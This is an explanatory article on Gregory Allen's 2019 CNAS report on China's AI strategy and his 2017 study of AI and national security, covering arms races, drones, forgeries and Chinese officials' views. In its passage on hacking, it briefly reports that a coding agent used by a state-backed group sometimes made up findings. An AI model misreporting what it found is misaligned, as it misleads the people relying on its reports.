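# Gregory C. Allen at CNAS and "Understanding China's AI Strategy", 2017–2019

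## Who is Gregory Allen, and how did he study China's AI policy?

Gregory C. Allen is an American analyst who works on artificial intelligence (AI), semiconductors and national security. In February 2019 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published his report *Understanding China's AI Strategy*. It contains 16 numbered findings, which Allen called judgments, about how China's leaders saw AI and how strong the country's AI industry was. Allen had earlier written *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* with Taniel Chan for the director of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Harvard's Belfer Center published that study in July 2017. The 2019 report matters to the history of AI safety in China because Allen spent parts of 2018 talking to Chinese diplomats, military scholars and executives, some of whom raised the dangers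 of AI and the prospects for arms control.

Allen came to the study of China's AI policy from technology and business strategy rather than Chinese studies. He studied political science at Washington University in St. Louis and earned a joint master's degree in public policy and business at Harvard. CNAS's biography, *Gregory C. Allen*, also lists posts at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the robot maker iRobot, Samsung, the consultancy Avascent and the rocket company Blue Origin.

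CNAS is a think tank that works on US defence and foreign policy, and its people move in and out of government. An adjunct fellow at a think tank is a part-time outside expert who usually keeps another job and writes and speaks under the think tank's name. In July 2017 CNAS called Allen "a new adjunct fellow" in the notes to a podcast about its 2017 study, *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*. He later became an adjunct senior fellow. It is unclear whether he was at Blue Origin during the fellowship, because MWC Barcelona's *Speaker Bio* lists the two posts side by side, while a biography from his Pentagon years on the GovExec site puts Blue Origin earlier. CNAS takes no institutional positions, so the views in the 2019 report are Allen's own.

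In September 2019 Allen joined the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (Stevens, 2019, *Gregory C. Allen to Serve as Chief of Strategy and Communications*), and he later became its director of strategy and policy. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, hired him in April 2022. He directed its Wadhwani AI Center from 2023 until CSIS named a successor in November 2025, and he announced his departure on *The AI Policy Podcast* in April 2026. He now heads his own firm, Decision Tree Research, according to SEMICON Taiwan's *Mr. Gregory Allen*.

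### China's plans and Washington's alarm

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google subsidiary DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. China then went through what Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence* calls an "artificial intelligence fever". That August, the joint operations centre of the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the People's Liberation Army (PLA), published an article arguing that the match had shown what AI could do for combat command.

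China's cabinet, the State Council, responded in July 2017 with *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), or AIDP. It sent the plan to every provincial government and ministry with an order to carry it out. Under the plan, China was to catch up in AI technology and applications by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and lead the world by 2030. Chinese industry was to have entered "the first echelon internationally" by 2020.

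Allen treated the AIDP and Made in China 2025, an industrial plan of May 2015 that covers many sectors besides AI, as the core of China's AI strategy. The plan of 2015 was for China first to reduce its dependence on foreign technology, by developing its own or acquiring it abroad, and then for its firms to win a share of world markets. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing traced citations between Chinese policy documents and found Made in China 2025 at the centre of the network of AI policies. They concluded that local governments had used it as their guide.

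The amount of money behind the plans is harder to establish because China had published no total. Allen wrote that it was "clearly in the tens of billions of dollars", citing two regional governments, Shanghai and Tianjin, that had each committed 100 billion yuan (about $14.7 billion). "Clearly" is a strong word for this evidence, since these were commitments to future funds and not money already spent.

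The AIDP was also less of a starting point than many Americans thought. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, which he wrote with Triolo and colleagues, the China scholar Rogier Creemers described it as a legacy of central planning rather than a moonshot, and compared Chinese policymaking to a champagne pyramid. Jeffrey Ding, in his March 2018 study for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, pointed out that local governments and companies were making AI plans before the AIDP, and that crucial parts of it came from older science and technology plans.

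Washington was already paying attention to AI when the plan appeared. The Obama administration had issued three reports on AI in late 2016, including a national research strategy. In November 2017 Paul Scharre, who directed the CNAS technology programme, wrote in his preface to Kania's *Battlefield Singularity*, a CNAS report on the PLA and AI, that AI was "fast heating up as a key area of strategic competition". Chinese talk of military-civil fusion, the policy of developing technology for commercial and military use together, added to the unease. A much later and more critical account, Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, also dates the American fear of losing such a race to 2017. It cites a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* by the contractor Booz Allen and by CSIS, Gregory Allen's future employer, that presented the contest as at least as consequential as the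 space race.

Allen thought most American commentary on China's AI was far from accurate, and he wrote the 2019 report to correct it. He also believed that the competition with China was real and that the United States needed more funding and large-scale change to win it.

### Other writing, 2017 to 2019

Allen's first widely read article of the period was about forgery, not China. In *AI Will Make Forging Anything Entirely Too Easy*, published in Wired on 1 July 2017, he argued that AI would soon make it impossible for people to trust recordings. In *The Future of Forgeries* (2017), the security writer Bruce Schneier agreed that forgers would have the advantage over detectors, but he worried less about forgeries fooling untrained listeners than about them fooling forensic analysts.

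In September 2017, Allen and Elsa Kania, a specialist on the Chinese military, published *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future of Artificial Intelligence* in *Foreign Policy*. They argued that Beijing had borrowed from the Obama administration's three reports on AI while Washington neglected them. Allen also wrote about Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to sort through drone video with neural networks, and argued that AI researchers should help with some military work.

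Allen then wrote CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2018) with Michael Horowitz, Scharre and others. It surveys possible uses of AI, from cyberattacks to tracing illicit money, and returns to the subject of the *Wired* article, forged audio and video. In July 2018, the group thought such forgeries were probably less than five years from fooling untrained people. According to his Pentagon biography, Allen wrote or co-wrote seven CNAS reports in all.

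### Four trips in the second half of 2018

Allen listed the events, with their hosts, in the acknowledgments of the 2019 report:

| Dates in 2018 | Event | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| 13–15 July | World Peace Forum, Beijing | Tsinghua University; Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs |
| 24–26 October | 8th Beijing Xiangshan Forum | China Academy of Military Science; China Institute of International Strategic Studies |
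| 14–15 November | Global Technology, Media, and Telecom Conference in Asia, Hong Kong | JP Morgan |
| 3–7 December | Fact-finding trip on Chinese technological innovation, Shenzhen | Atlantic Council's Scowcroft Center; Swedish Ministry of Foreign Affairs |

That makes 13 days of scheduled events. The World Peace Forum is a conference on international relations, where Allen also sat in on a private roundtable about AI. Xiangshan is a defence forum co-hosted by the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's research academy. The Hong Kong conference was for investors. Shenzhen is the centre of China's electronics industry, though Allen did not link any particular finding to his week there.

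Around these events he met senior officials of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, leaders of military AI research organisations, scholars at government think tanks and executives of AI companies. He thanked "dozens of individuals" and promised anonymity to those who had asked for it.

Allen wrote *Understanding China's AI Strategy* for American policymakers. After publication, he discussed the findings on the *South China Morning Post*'s podcast, Inside China Tech (2019). In April 2019 he presented them to Strategic Multilayer Assessment (SMA), a Pentagon research programme. SMA's summary of the talk is also titled *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019).

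### Speeches, documents and private talks

The evidence for the 16 judgments varies widely in quality, and Allen often mixed public speeches, published documents and private conversations in a single paragraph.

Allen heard some of the speeches himself. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, spoke at the World Peace Forum about AI as a shared threat. At Xiangshan, a general from the Central Military Commission and an executive of the arms maker NORINCO described the wars they expected. In Hong Kong, Bing Xu, a cofounder of the computer-vision company SenseTime, addressed potential investors. All of them spoke under their own names to a full room, so Allen is unlikely to have invented or badly misreported their remarks. But his notes give no transcript or recording for any of these speeches, so readers can't check the remarks in context.

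Two speeches from the same autumn are easier to check because Allen knew them from published texts. Xi Jinping spoke about AI to the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, at a study session in late October. In November Tan Tieniu, deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the standing committee of China's legislature how far the country still depended on American technology. Because Tan was addressing a senior Chinese audience, his speech is probably better evidence of what the leadership was hearing than a keynote at a conference for foreigners.

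Most of the report's 98 notes cite published documents. These include the AIDP, Made in China 2025, Tsinghua's survey of the Chinese AI sector, government white papers on AI standards and AI security, and a Chinese position paper for the United Nations. For many of the Chinese texts, Allen relied on translations by a small group of volunteers and scholars, and he thanked ten of them by name, starting with Ding and Kania. Kania, Creemers and two others quickly produced a full translation of the AIDP, which was out by 1 August 2017, and Kania and Creemers published Xi's remarks in English on 5 November 2018, within days of the session.

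Because Allen depended on translators, he could read only the Chinese texts they thought worth translating. Some of them also had firm views that did not always match his. Ding built an index of AI capability that put China at about half the American level. A year later, Allen accepted, with caveats, Tsinghua's finding that China belonged in the top group.

Readers can catch minor dating errors in the 2019 report only where Allen cites a source. For example, the online text, dated 6 February 2019, describes a Chinese drone maker negotiating sales in "November 2019", but the news story cited in his note is from November 2018.

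Readers can't check the private conversations in the same way, and some of the most interesting claims depend on them. Allen wrote that China believes the United States will spend too much on maintaining its older weapons and too little on the new ones that could defeat them. His source was one think tank scholar. The scholar may well have been describing a common view in Beijing, but Allen generalized from one person to "China believes." He also reported that no computer scientist he met outside SenseTime had heard of Parrots, the company's software for building AI systems, but he did not say how many he had asked. He chose which four weaknesses of Chinese AI to discuss by how often they came up in his meetings, again without giving a count.

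The hosts of the two Beijing forums chose the guests and speakers, and a foreign guest is unlikely to meet officials who prefer not to talk to foreigners. Several of the speakers also had interests to promote. The NORINCO executive's company makes weapons, and Xu wanted investors. Allen recognized this problem in Fu Ying's case. In a note, he describes her as important in "advancing Chinese interests before American think tank audiences" and refers the reader to a Hoover Institution study of Chinese influence.

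Chinese analysts had been reading American work on AI, including Allen's. In September 2018, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank, issued a white paper on AI security that included a section summarizing the 2017 study. It also urged Beijing to avoid AI arms races. Allen took this close reading as a sign of how seriously China followed American work, and he was surely right. But it also means that when a Chinese analyst voiced a worry familiar in Washington, the worry may have come partly from American writing. The worry could still be sincere, since people can be persuaded by what they read, but it is harder to treat Chinese and American concern as two independent findings.

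Allen acknowledged in his introduction that China's leadership is a large group with diverse views, and that any attempt to generalise about it is "inherently presumptuous and essentially guaranteed to oversimplify". His headings are much less cautious. He begins Judgments 1 and 2 with what "China's leadership – including President Xi Jinping –", or a close variant, "believes", and in later ones he writes about "China's government" as if it had one mind. An official who read only the headings could easily have concluded that China's approach to AI was top-down and monolithic, an idea Ding had listed as a common myth because ministries, companies, laboratories and local governments were all pursuing their own interests.

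## What did the 2017 Harvard study say about AI and national security?

Allen and Chan wrote the 2017 study for Jason Matheny, then the director of IARPA. Their advisers were Joseph Nye, the political scientist who coined the term "soft power", and Gautam Mukunda, a scholar of leadership and military innovation. The Washington Times (2017) called the study "government-sponsored", which is a little misleading, since the funding Allen and Chan acknowledged came from three bodies at Harvard. The 132-page study was out by 18 July 2017, when the trade publication Defense & Aerospace Report ran a notice of it, *Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs* (2017). China made the AIDP public two days later, so Allen and Chan had not seen it when they wrote the study.

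Allen and Chan's main claim was that future progress in AI would change national security at least as much as nuclear weapons, aircraft, computers and biotechnology had. They made a more modest claim about the AI of 2017, which they thought could already automate much of the work of reading satellite images and defending computer networks. They could support that claim with working technology, but their forecast relied mostly on historical comparisons, so its reliability depends on how good those comparisons are.

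### Drones, forgeries and inventions

Allen and Chan expected AI to affect military, information and economic superiority. They thought it would create new weapons and make existing military capabilities cheaper. A drone that can deliver a parcel over a long distance without a pilot can also deliver a bomb. Weak states and terrorist groups could therefore acquire a kind of long-range precision strike that only rich states had been able to afford.

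They made a similar argument about hacking. The most damaging intrusions, which specialists call advanced persistent threats, take skilled teams months of work, and few countries have many people who can do it. If software did most of that work, an attacker's capacity would depend on money rather than on the supply of trained hackers, and criminals could buy the capability on the black market.

This forecast has held up well. In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used its coding agent against about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80 to 90 percent of the work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and the model sometimes made up findings. Because the group had state backing, the case is better evidence for automation than for the spread of hacking to weaker actors. Anthropic had described a case in August 2025 that is better evidence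 of that spread, in which one criminal used the same tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them.

Allen and Chan expected AI to help both those seeking the truth and those spreading lies. Intelligence agencies would have more sources of information than ever, but anyone could use forged audio and video to lie more persuasively. Early in 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video call in which they faked the company's chief financial officer. By late 2025, ordinary consumers could generate short videos with matching speech from a typed description. Allen and Chan also predicted that forgery would "challenge the basis of trust across many institutions". That prediction is much harder to test, because trust in institutions was already falling in many countries before forgeries became convincing.

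Allen and Chan argued that AI could affect the economy by speeding up invention itself. A country that invents faster gains in every industry, including the arms industry, and can put some of the gains into better AI. The best-known early example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which won two of its makers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Allen and Chan also warned that widespread automation might bring developed countries something like the "resource curse", the tendency of oil states to neglect their citizens because the government's income doesn't depend on the citizens' work.

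"Artificial Intelligence and National Security" was less accurate in predicting that population would matter less to national power and that small countries with an edge in AI would "punch far above their weight". In 2026 the strongest models come from the United States and China, two of the three most populous countries. Building such models takes enormous amounts of capital, and large economies have more of it.

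### Disruptive innovation and the price of a drone

The military argument draws on a theory from business schools. Clayton Christensen of Harvard used the term "disruptive innovation" for a product that is cheap and at first worse by the standards of an industry's best customers. Established firms ignore it because those customers don't want it. The product improves until it's good enough for most buyers, and by then those firms have built their whole organisation around the expensive version. Mukunda had applied the theory to navies. Before the First World War the Royal Navy was very good at building better battleships, and then German submarines nearly defeated Britain.

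Allen thought the American military was open to the same danger. In a Reddit question-and-answer session, which Nextgov's *Now Is the Time to Think About How Artificial Intelligence Will Change* summarised, he contrasted AI with stealth technology, which is so expensive and complicated that "nobody else can do it". If AI turned out to be cheap and commercially available, it could make much of what the US military "loves about itself" obsolete. Chinese strategists had a more hopeful version of the same idea, called leapfrog development. The theory fits armies less neatly than firms, because a firm learns that it has been overtaken when its sales fall, while an army may go decades without a war that tests its equipment. Allen and Chan proposed war games to find the disruptive weapons before an enemy did.

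The study's most vivid example of disruption contains a mistake. Allen and Chan estimated that a military could buy a million drones for the price of one high-end aircraft. At $1,000 a drone, the price of a $100 million aircraft would buy only 100,000, and a million drones would cost $1 billion. They added that falling prices might bring the number close to a billion. But even $1 billion would buy only 20 million drones if the price fell 95 percent, to $50 each, and buying a billion would require a price of $1 each.

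Range is also a problem, since a $1,000 drone in 2017 could fly only a few miles. "Artificial Intelligence and National Security" asks readers to imagine a low-cost drone that could fly as far as a Canada goose, about 1,500 miles in a day, and asks how an aircraft carrier and its escorts would cope with millions of them. The closest equivalent today is probably the Iranian-designed Shahed-136, which Russia has fired at Ukraine in large numbers. Most estimates give it a range of more than 1,000 miles and a price in the tens of thousands of dollars. At $35,000 each, the price of the $100 million aircraft would buy fewer than 3,000.

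That is still several times the number of missile launch cells on a carrier's escorts, so the main argument still holds. The defender runs out of expensive missiles before the attacker runs out of cheap drones. Far fewer drones can also do serious damage. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 small drones into Russia in trucks and attacked bombers at several air bases, destroying about ten aircraft by American estimates. But human operators flew those drones, and the war in Ukraine has so far been stronger evidence for the power of cheap hardware than for that of AI, though AI becomes more important as jamming cuts the link between pilot and drone.

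### Four technologies and a scorecard

To work out what the government should do, Allen and Chan looked at how the United States had managed nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biotechnology. They compared the technologies on five dimensions:

- destructive potential;
- cost;
- complexity, meaning how much expertise and organisation the technology demands;
- dual-use potential;
- how difficult it is for outsiders to monitor.

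Allen and Chan thought AI could combine great destructive potential with low cost and low complexity, while civilian and military users shared the same technology and rivals could hide what they were doing. They called this a possible "worst-case scenario". The spread of AI might then be harder to limit than that of nuclear weapons, which require a large and expensive industry, much of which satellites and inspectors can find.

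Nine years later, the worst case looks about half right. Training a leading model takes huge numbers of specialised chips in data centres that are visible from space, so governments can use chips as leverage. But once a company has trained a model, copying it costs almost nothing, and several companies let anyone download theirs. AI is therefore hard to place at a single point on the scales for cost and monitoring.

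Allen and Chan then graded the government in each case on three goals: preserving American technological leadership, supporting peaceful use and managing catastrophic risk. The goals often conflict, because keeping a technology secret to protect a lead also keeps it from civilian industry. Managing catastrophic risk is especially hard to grade. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought a nuclear war, but they came close more than once, and with slightly worse luck the same policies would have been graded a failure.

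### Five lessons and their evidence

The comparison produced five lessons. The first was that radical technologies lead governments to consider radical policies. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put the world's atomic energy under an international authority, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan.

Allen and Chan's second lesson, the most important in the study, was that arms races are "sometimes unavoidable, but they can be managed". Their main evidence is a declaration that the great powers discussed at The Hague in 1899. They write that fear of bombing from the air led to a treaty against weaponised aircraft, but that states soon gave up their restraint and the treaty did nothing to prevent the air war of 1914–18. They concluded that military uses of AI would be "as irresistible as aircraft" and that preventing their expansion was "likely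 impossible".

The history is weaker evidence than it looks. The declaration covered explosives dropped from balloons "or by other new methods", four years before the Wright brothers flew, and was due to expire after five years. Simonite's (2017) *Wired* article, *AI Could Revolutionize War as much as Nukes*, correctly described a moratorium that lapsed. When other powers renewed the ban in 1907, France, Germany and Russia did not join. The case shows that states will not extend a temporary ban once the weapon becomes useful, but not what would have happened to a permanent ban that included every major power.

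In other cases, countries have held back from using a weapon. In 1995 governments agreed to ban lasers designed to blind soldiers before any army had used them on a large scale, and the ban has largely held. Poison gas, which another of the 1899 declarations covered, killed tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War, yet the main armies in Europe did not use it on the battlefield in the Second. Four selected cases can't establish a general law, and the claim that nobody can prevent military AI depends mainly on the aircraft case. The claim may still be true for a reason unrelated to aircraft, which is that AI is useful for so many military tasks, from repairs to targeting, that a general ban is much harder to imagine than a ban on blinding lasers.

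Allen and Chan used the Rolls-Royce Nene jet engine to show that government must both promote and restrain commercial technology. In 1946, Britain's government allowed the company to sell the Nene to the Soviet Union. Soviet engineers copied it and put the copy in the MiG-15 fighter, which British and American airmen later faced in the Korean War. The sale is a good example of the danger of ignoring dual use, though an engine is easier to keep at home than a published algorithm. Allen and Chan also noticed that relations between the US government and some leading AI laboratories were tense. They were right to worry. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, and Google decided not to renew the contract.

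Allen and Chan's fourth lesson was that safety improved in all four cases when the government gave a formal organisation the job of improving it, along with money, good people and the authority "to win bureaucratic fights". Their best evidence is nuclear submarines. Admiral Hyman Rickover's office controlled the US Navy's reactors from design to crew training, and the navy has never reported a reactor accident. The Soviet navy, which was in more of a hurry, lost sailors to reactor accidents on K-19 in 1961 and K-27 in 1968. But Rickover had one customer, a small number of reactor designs and the power to keep a ship in port, advantages that an AI regulator would lack.

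The study's last lesson was that the national interest changes with the technology. By the late 1960s biological weapons were becoming cheaper and simpler to make. The United States already had nuclear weapons and gained little from another means of mass killing, while poorer enemies could gain a great deal. President Nixon gave up the American programme in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. This is the most original of the five lessons, because it gives a powerful state a selfish reason for restraint. It is also hard to reconcile with the claim about irresistible weapons, since the United States gave this one up. But the Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its own programme, as a sceptic of AI treaties would expect with a weapon that is hard to monitor.

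### What Allen and Chan wanted Washington to do

Their 11 recommendations follow the three goals:

| Goal | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Preserve US technological leadership | Hold AI war games; fund diverse, long-term strategic analysis; favour military research that offers a lasting advantage or reduces key risks; invest in "counter-AI" for attack and defence |
| Support peaceful use | Give DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency), IARPA and two other funders more money for basic research; ask industry for information on dual-use AI; expand In-Q-Tel, a venture fund that serves the intelligence agencies |
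| Manage catastrophic risks | Study which uses of AI to restrict by treaty; create AI-safety organisations in the Pentagon and the intelligence community; have DARPA fund fail-safe technology; explore technical defences against forgery |

Allen and Chan thought a general ban was unrealistic, but they recommended that the National Security Council and the State Department work out which particular uses of AI the United States would be better off restricting by treaty, as it had done with biological weapons. In 2023 the State Department issued a milder measure, a nonbinding declaration on responsible military use of AI. More than 50 governments have endorsed it, but China has not.

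Governments have done more to create safety organisations. Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute in late 2023, and the National Security Agency opened an AI Security Center the same year. In 2025 the British institute replaced "safety" with "security" in its name, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both institutes test advanced models, which is close to the work Allen and Chan had in mind. But they are civilian bodies and began without legal power to stop a company from releasing a model. They were weak by the study's standard, which was whether a safety organisation had the authority to win disputes.

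Allen and Chan also called for a "RAND Corporation for AI". The US Air Force had created RAND after the Second World War to think about future weapons, and its analysts went on to shape American nuclear strategy. Matheny, who had been the study's client at IARPA, partly met this call after leaving the agency by founding the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in early 2019. Its staff analyse AI and national security and translate Chinese documents. The Pentagon funded the original RAND, but CSET's first $55 million came from a foundation, Open Philanthropy. That gave CSET more freedom, but less access to secret information and no military sponsor waiting for its advice. Matheny became president of RAND in 2022.

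### Readers in Washington and Beijing

American reporters mostly wrote about the weapons rather than the recommendations. The Washington Times opened with the possibility that AI could destroy humanity, then discussed robot assassins and driverless car bombs. It also mistakenly described AlphaGo, which had beaten a South Korean player, as a South Korean program. Simonite began with the Hague declaration and quoted Allen's view that militaries around the world had "essentially come to the same conclusion" that AI was too powerful to resist.

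The newspaper's mention of a danger to humanity had a basis in the study. Allen and Chan wrote that general AI, a system with the full range of human intellectual abilities, could pose an existential threat, though they called the hypotheses behind this "speculative but plausible". They also reported that most researchers thought general AI was several decades away, so they concentrated on narrower systems. That was a fair summary of opinion in 2017, but it is now out of date. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the combined forecast gave even odds of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, and by late 2026 some leaders of the main laboratories expected general AI within a few years. Allen had also told his Reddit audience, in Nextgov's paraphrase, that general AI would require techniques beyond deep learning. Today's strongest systems are far more general than anything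 he was describing, and they still rely on deep learning.

Specialists took the study seriously. Zwetsloot (2018) listed it first among the overview readings in a syllabus on AI and international security, although the list seems to be alphabetical. He also gave nuclear, cyber and biotechnology their own headings as analogies for AI, and added general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which Allen and Chan had not used as a case. The electricity comparison leads to different advice, because a country gains from electricity by spreading it through the economy and has much less reason to guard it like a weapon. Allen and Chan firmly expected AI to have a revolutionary effect on warfare, while the Congressional Research Service reported in January 2019 that most analysts expected the effect to be at least evolutionary and perhaps revolutionary.

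The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) summarised the study in a white paper that has much in common with it, as the English excerpts in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) show. CAICT's analysts also worried about forged content and the use of AI in military operations, and they complained that research on AI security lagged behind research on applications. But they counted censorship and monitoring public opinion among the useful security applications of AI. Their call to avoid an arms race takes up half a sentence in a passage on ethics, and the chapter containing it begins by urging China to "firmly grasp the strategic initiative of international competition".

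The study was one of at least two Western sources for CAICT's white paper, which also mentions the Asilomar Principles, guidelines for AI that Western researchers drew up in 2017. Still, when a PLA think tank scholar told Allen in July 2018 that AI was cheap, easy to spread and hard to monitor, his description was very close to the "worst-case scenario" that Allen had published a year earlier.

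## What did Chinese officials say about military AI, and did they mean it?

The PLA scholar was one of several people who warned Allen about military AI in 2018. At another Beijing forum that year, Allen heard a general and an arms executive look forward to it. He reported both views in judgments 3 to 6 of his CNAS study. He concluded that most of China's leaders thought greater military use of AI was inevitable and were "aggressively pursuing it", but he did not think this made the warnings insincere.

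### Warnings from diplomats and scholars

The most prominent warning came from Fu Ying, then vice-chair of the foreign affairs committee of China's legislature, in a keynote speech at the World Peace Forum in Beijing on 15 July 2018. She said that Chinese technologists and policymakers agreed that AI was a threat to mankind, and that "we should cooperate to preemptively prevent the threat of AI". She added that China wanted a leading role in creating the norms. Fu later led unofficial talks on military AI between Tsinghua University and Brookings, and in 2020 she published an article on reducing the risks with John Allen, a retired American general. Her continued work on the subject suggests that she wasn't only trying to please a foreign audience.

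Diplomats and PLA scholars expressed similar concerns to Gregory Allen in private. One official feared that AI "will lower the threshold of military action", because a state that risks no soldiers has less reason to hold back. Others worried that without agreed norms, one side would misread the actions of the other's machines and a small clash would grow into a war neither wanted. Allen did not name them, but Yao Yunzhu, a retired PLA major general, made the same argument about the threshold publicly at the Xiangshan Forum. According to the South China Morning Post, she said that sending robots into combat might prevent casualties, "but in the same way it also makes war easier".

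The PLA scholar supported "mechanisms that are similar to arms control" for AI in cybersecurity and military robotics, though he thought AI would be hard to monitor. His doubt was reasonable, because a remotely piloted drone and one that picks its own targets may look identical and differ only in their software, which the owner can change after inspectors leave.

Official documents contained much less. CAICT's September 2018 white paper has half a sentence on avoiding arms races. The AIDP includes a promise to "deepen international cooperation" on AI rules but does not mention arms races.

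Nearly all the speakers were addressing foreigners, but Chinese experts also wrote about military AI for each other. Ryan Fedasiuk of CSET reviewed this Chinese-language writing in *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities* (2020) and found widespread concern about strategic stability and unintended escalation. Few of these experts can have expected many American readers, so their articles are probably better evidence than any of the speeches that the worry was real, at least among specialists.

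### A general, an arms maker and a small helicopter

On 24 October 2018 Major General Ding Xiangrong, deputy director of the general office of the Central Military Commission, told the Xiangshan Forum that China wanted to bring its armed forces closer to the level of the world's leading militaries. It would do so, he said, by exploiting a military revolution in information technology and "intelligent technology". PLA writers expect "intelligentized" warfare to follow the present stage, which depends on networks, sensors and guided weapons.

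Zeng Yi, a senior executive at NORINCO, went much further the next day. "In future battlegrounds, there will be no people fighting," he said. He predicted that lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, would be commonplace by 2025. He also thought that an "AI cluster" might come to dominate military command, though he didn't explain how.

Zeng had weapons to sell, but the PLA was also hiring researchers. In early 2018 its National University of Defense Technology set up two research centres in Beijing, one for unmanned systems and one for AI, and within about a year each had more than 100 researchers. The AI centre worked on robotics, drone swarms, wireless communications and cybersecurity. Allen ranked the centres among the largest and fastest-growing government AI research organisations in the world. They were still much smaller than leading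 companies such as SenseTime, which had about 600 researchers, and DeepMind, which had about 700 staff.

Allen's main example of an autonomous weapon on the market was the Blowfish A2, a 38-kilogram helicopter drone made by the Chinese company Ziyan. Ehret (2018), in *China steps up drone race with stealth aircraft*, reported that Abu Dhabi had already bought it and that Saudi Arabia and Pakistan were negotiating. Allen misdated these talks by a year. A Ziyan manager told Ehret that the company could fit an AK-47 or a machine gun, "whatever the customer wants".

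Ehret wrote nothing about the drone's autonomy, so Allen relied on Ziyan's website, which advertised that the Blowfish "autonomously performs more complex combat missions", including precision strikes. This is a sales claim, not a test result, and it is unclear from it whether the drone or its operator chooses the target. China's larger drone exports are also weak evidence of autonomy, because human pilots flew most of those aircraft remotely. Chinese companies found buyers partly because the United States had refused to sell its own drones.

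In November 2019 the US defence secretary, Mark Esper, warned that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones advertised as fully autonomous and able to carry out lethal strikes. Parts of his warning follow Allen's report almost phrase by phrase, and Allen had joined the Pentagon's AI centre two months earlier, so the warning is unlikely to be independent confirmation of Allen's account.

Allen also described the use of AI for surveillance in Xinjiang, the home region of the Uighur minority. General Wang Ning of the People's Armed Police boasted at Xiangshan that big data and face recognition had helped authorities there intercept "1200 terror organizations" that were still planning attacks. The number is hard to believe. In 2019 Human Rights Watch examined an app used by the Xinjiang police and found that it flagged people for lawful behaviour, such as using too much electricity. Allen thought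 that China's surveillance AI, like its robotic weapons, ran counter to its stated goal of avoiding an arms race. But the surveillance in Xinjiang, though strong evidence of repression, is weak evidence about arms races because watching a country's own citizens doesn't threaten a rival's army.

### The leapfrog argument

Whatever its dangers, military AI offered Chinese strategists a chance to leapfrog the United States. Leapfrogging means skipping a stage of technology in which a rival leads and adopting the next one first. Many countries with few landlines, for example, went straight to mobile phones. The military version resembles Christensen's theory of disruption. America's stealth aircraft, carriers and precision munitions are the expensive established products, and their makers and political backers won't give them up. China has less stake in its existing weapons. Its military spending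 tripled between 2007 and 2017, before adjusting for inflation, and its officers already considered many of their weapons obsolete. Allen cited China's investment in cheap, long-range robotic submarines, which could threaten American carriers at a fraction of the cost of matching them.

Allen somewhat overstated how official the idea of leapfrogging in national security was. He says the AIDP identifies AI as a "historic opportunity" for it. But in the passage he quotes in a note, the State Council connects "leapfrog development" with the country's competitiveness in general, and national security is one item in a list, though Zeng did apply the phrase to weapons.

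The comparison with phones is also misleading. Poor countries could skip landlines because foreign companies sold them complete mobile networks, but no company sells a complete AI-based army. AI can improve existing aircraft and ships as well as replace them, which helps the country that already has the best ones. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has little combat data to train or test its AI systems on. China has also kept building conventional ships rather than skipping that stage. It commissioned its second aircraft carrier ten months after Allen's report appeared and its third in 2025.

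CSET's later research supports Allen's view of China's effort more than his view of its prospects. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Fedasiuk and two colleagues used procurement records to estimate that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. But in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of Chinese-language articles in which defence experts complained about shortcomings in data, networks and testing. The PLA should have acquired good data and networks in the stage before "intelligentized" warfare, and if AI depends on them, China can't skip that stage.

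### Why building weapons proves little

Allen's reasoning about sincerity is the best part of these four judgments. "Lamenting arms race dynamics while aggressively participating in them is a common story," he wrote. President Eisenhower, for example, spoke movingly in 1953 about the cost of armaments, but the American nuclear stockpile grew from about 1,000 warheads to about 20,000 while he was in office.

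A government may most want both sides to hold back but most fear being the only one that does. Without a treaty it trusts, it will build the weapons and regret having to. A government that only pretends to regret the race will build them too, so the existence of a weapons programme doesn't show whether the regret is sincere.

A better test of a government's sincerity is how it responds when other countries offer a limit that would bind everyone. A sincere government should want the limit to be strict enough to restrain its rivals, and should accept being restrained too. China faced this test in April 2018, when states met in Geneva to discuss lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Allen found the "strongest behavioral indication" of possible insincerity in China's position paper for the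 meeting. He wrote that China supported a worldwide ban but defined the weapons so narrowly that the ban would be "both unnecessary and useless".

Allen got one detail wrong, because China's paper did not include support for a ban, as Kania (2018) pointed out in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. China's delegates called for a ban in the meeting on 13 April, two days after the date on the paper, and stressed that it should cover only the use of the weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots still welcomed the call and, in a statement published by Human Rights Watch (2018), added China to its list of countries in favour of a ban, which then had 26 names. The correction slightly strengthens Allen's case, because China got credit for supporting a ban while reserving the right to build the weapons.

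### China's five criteria

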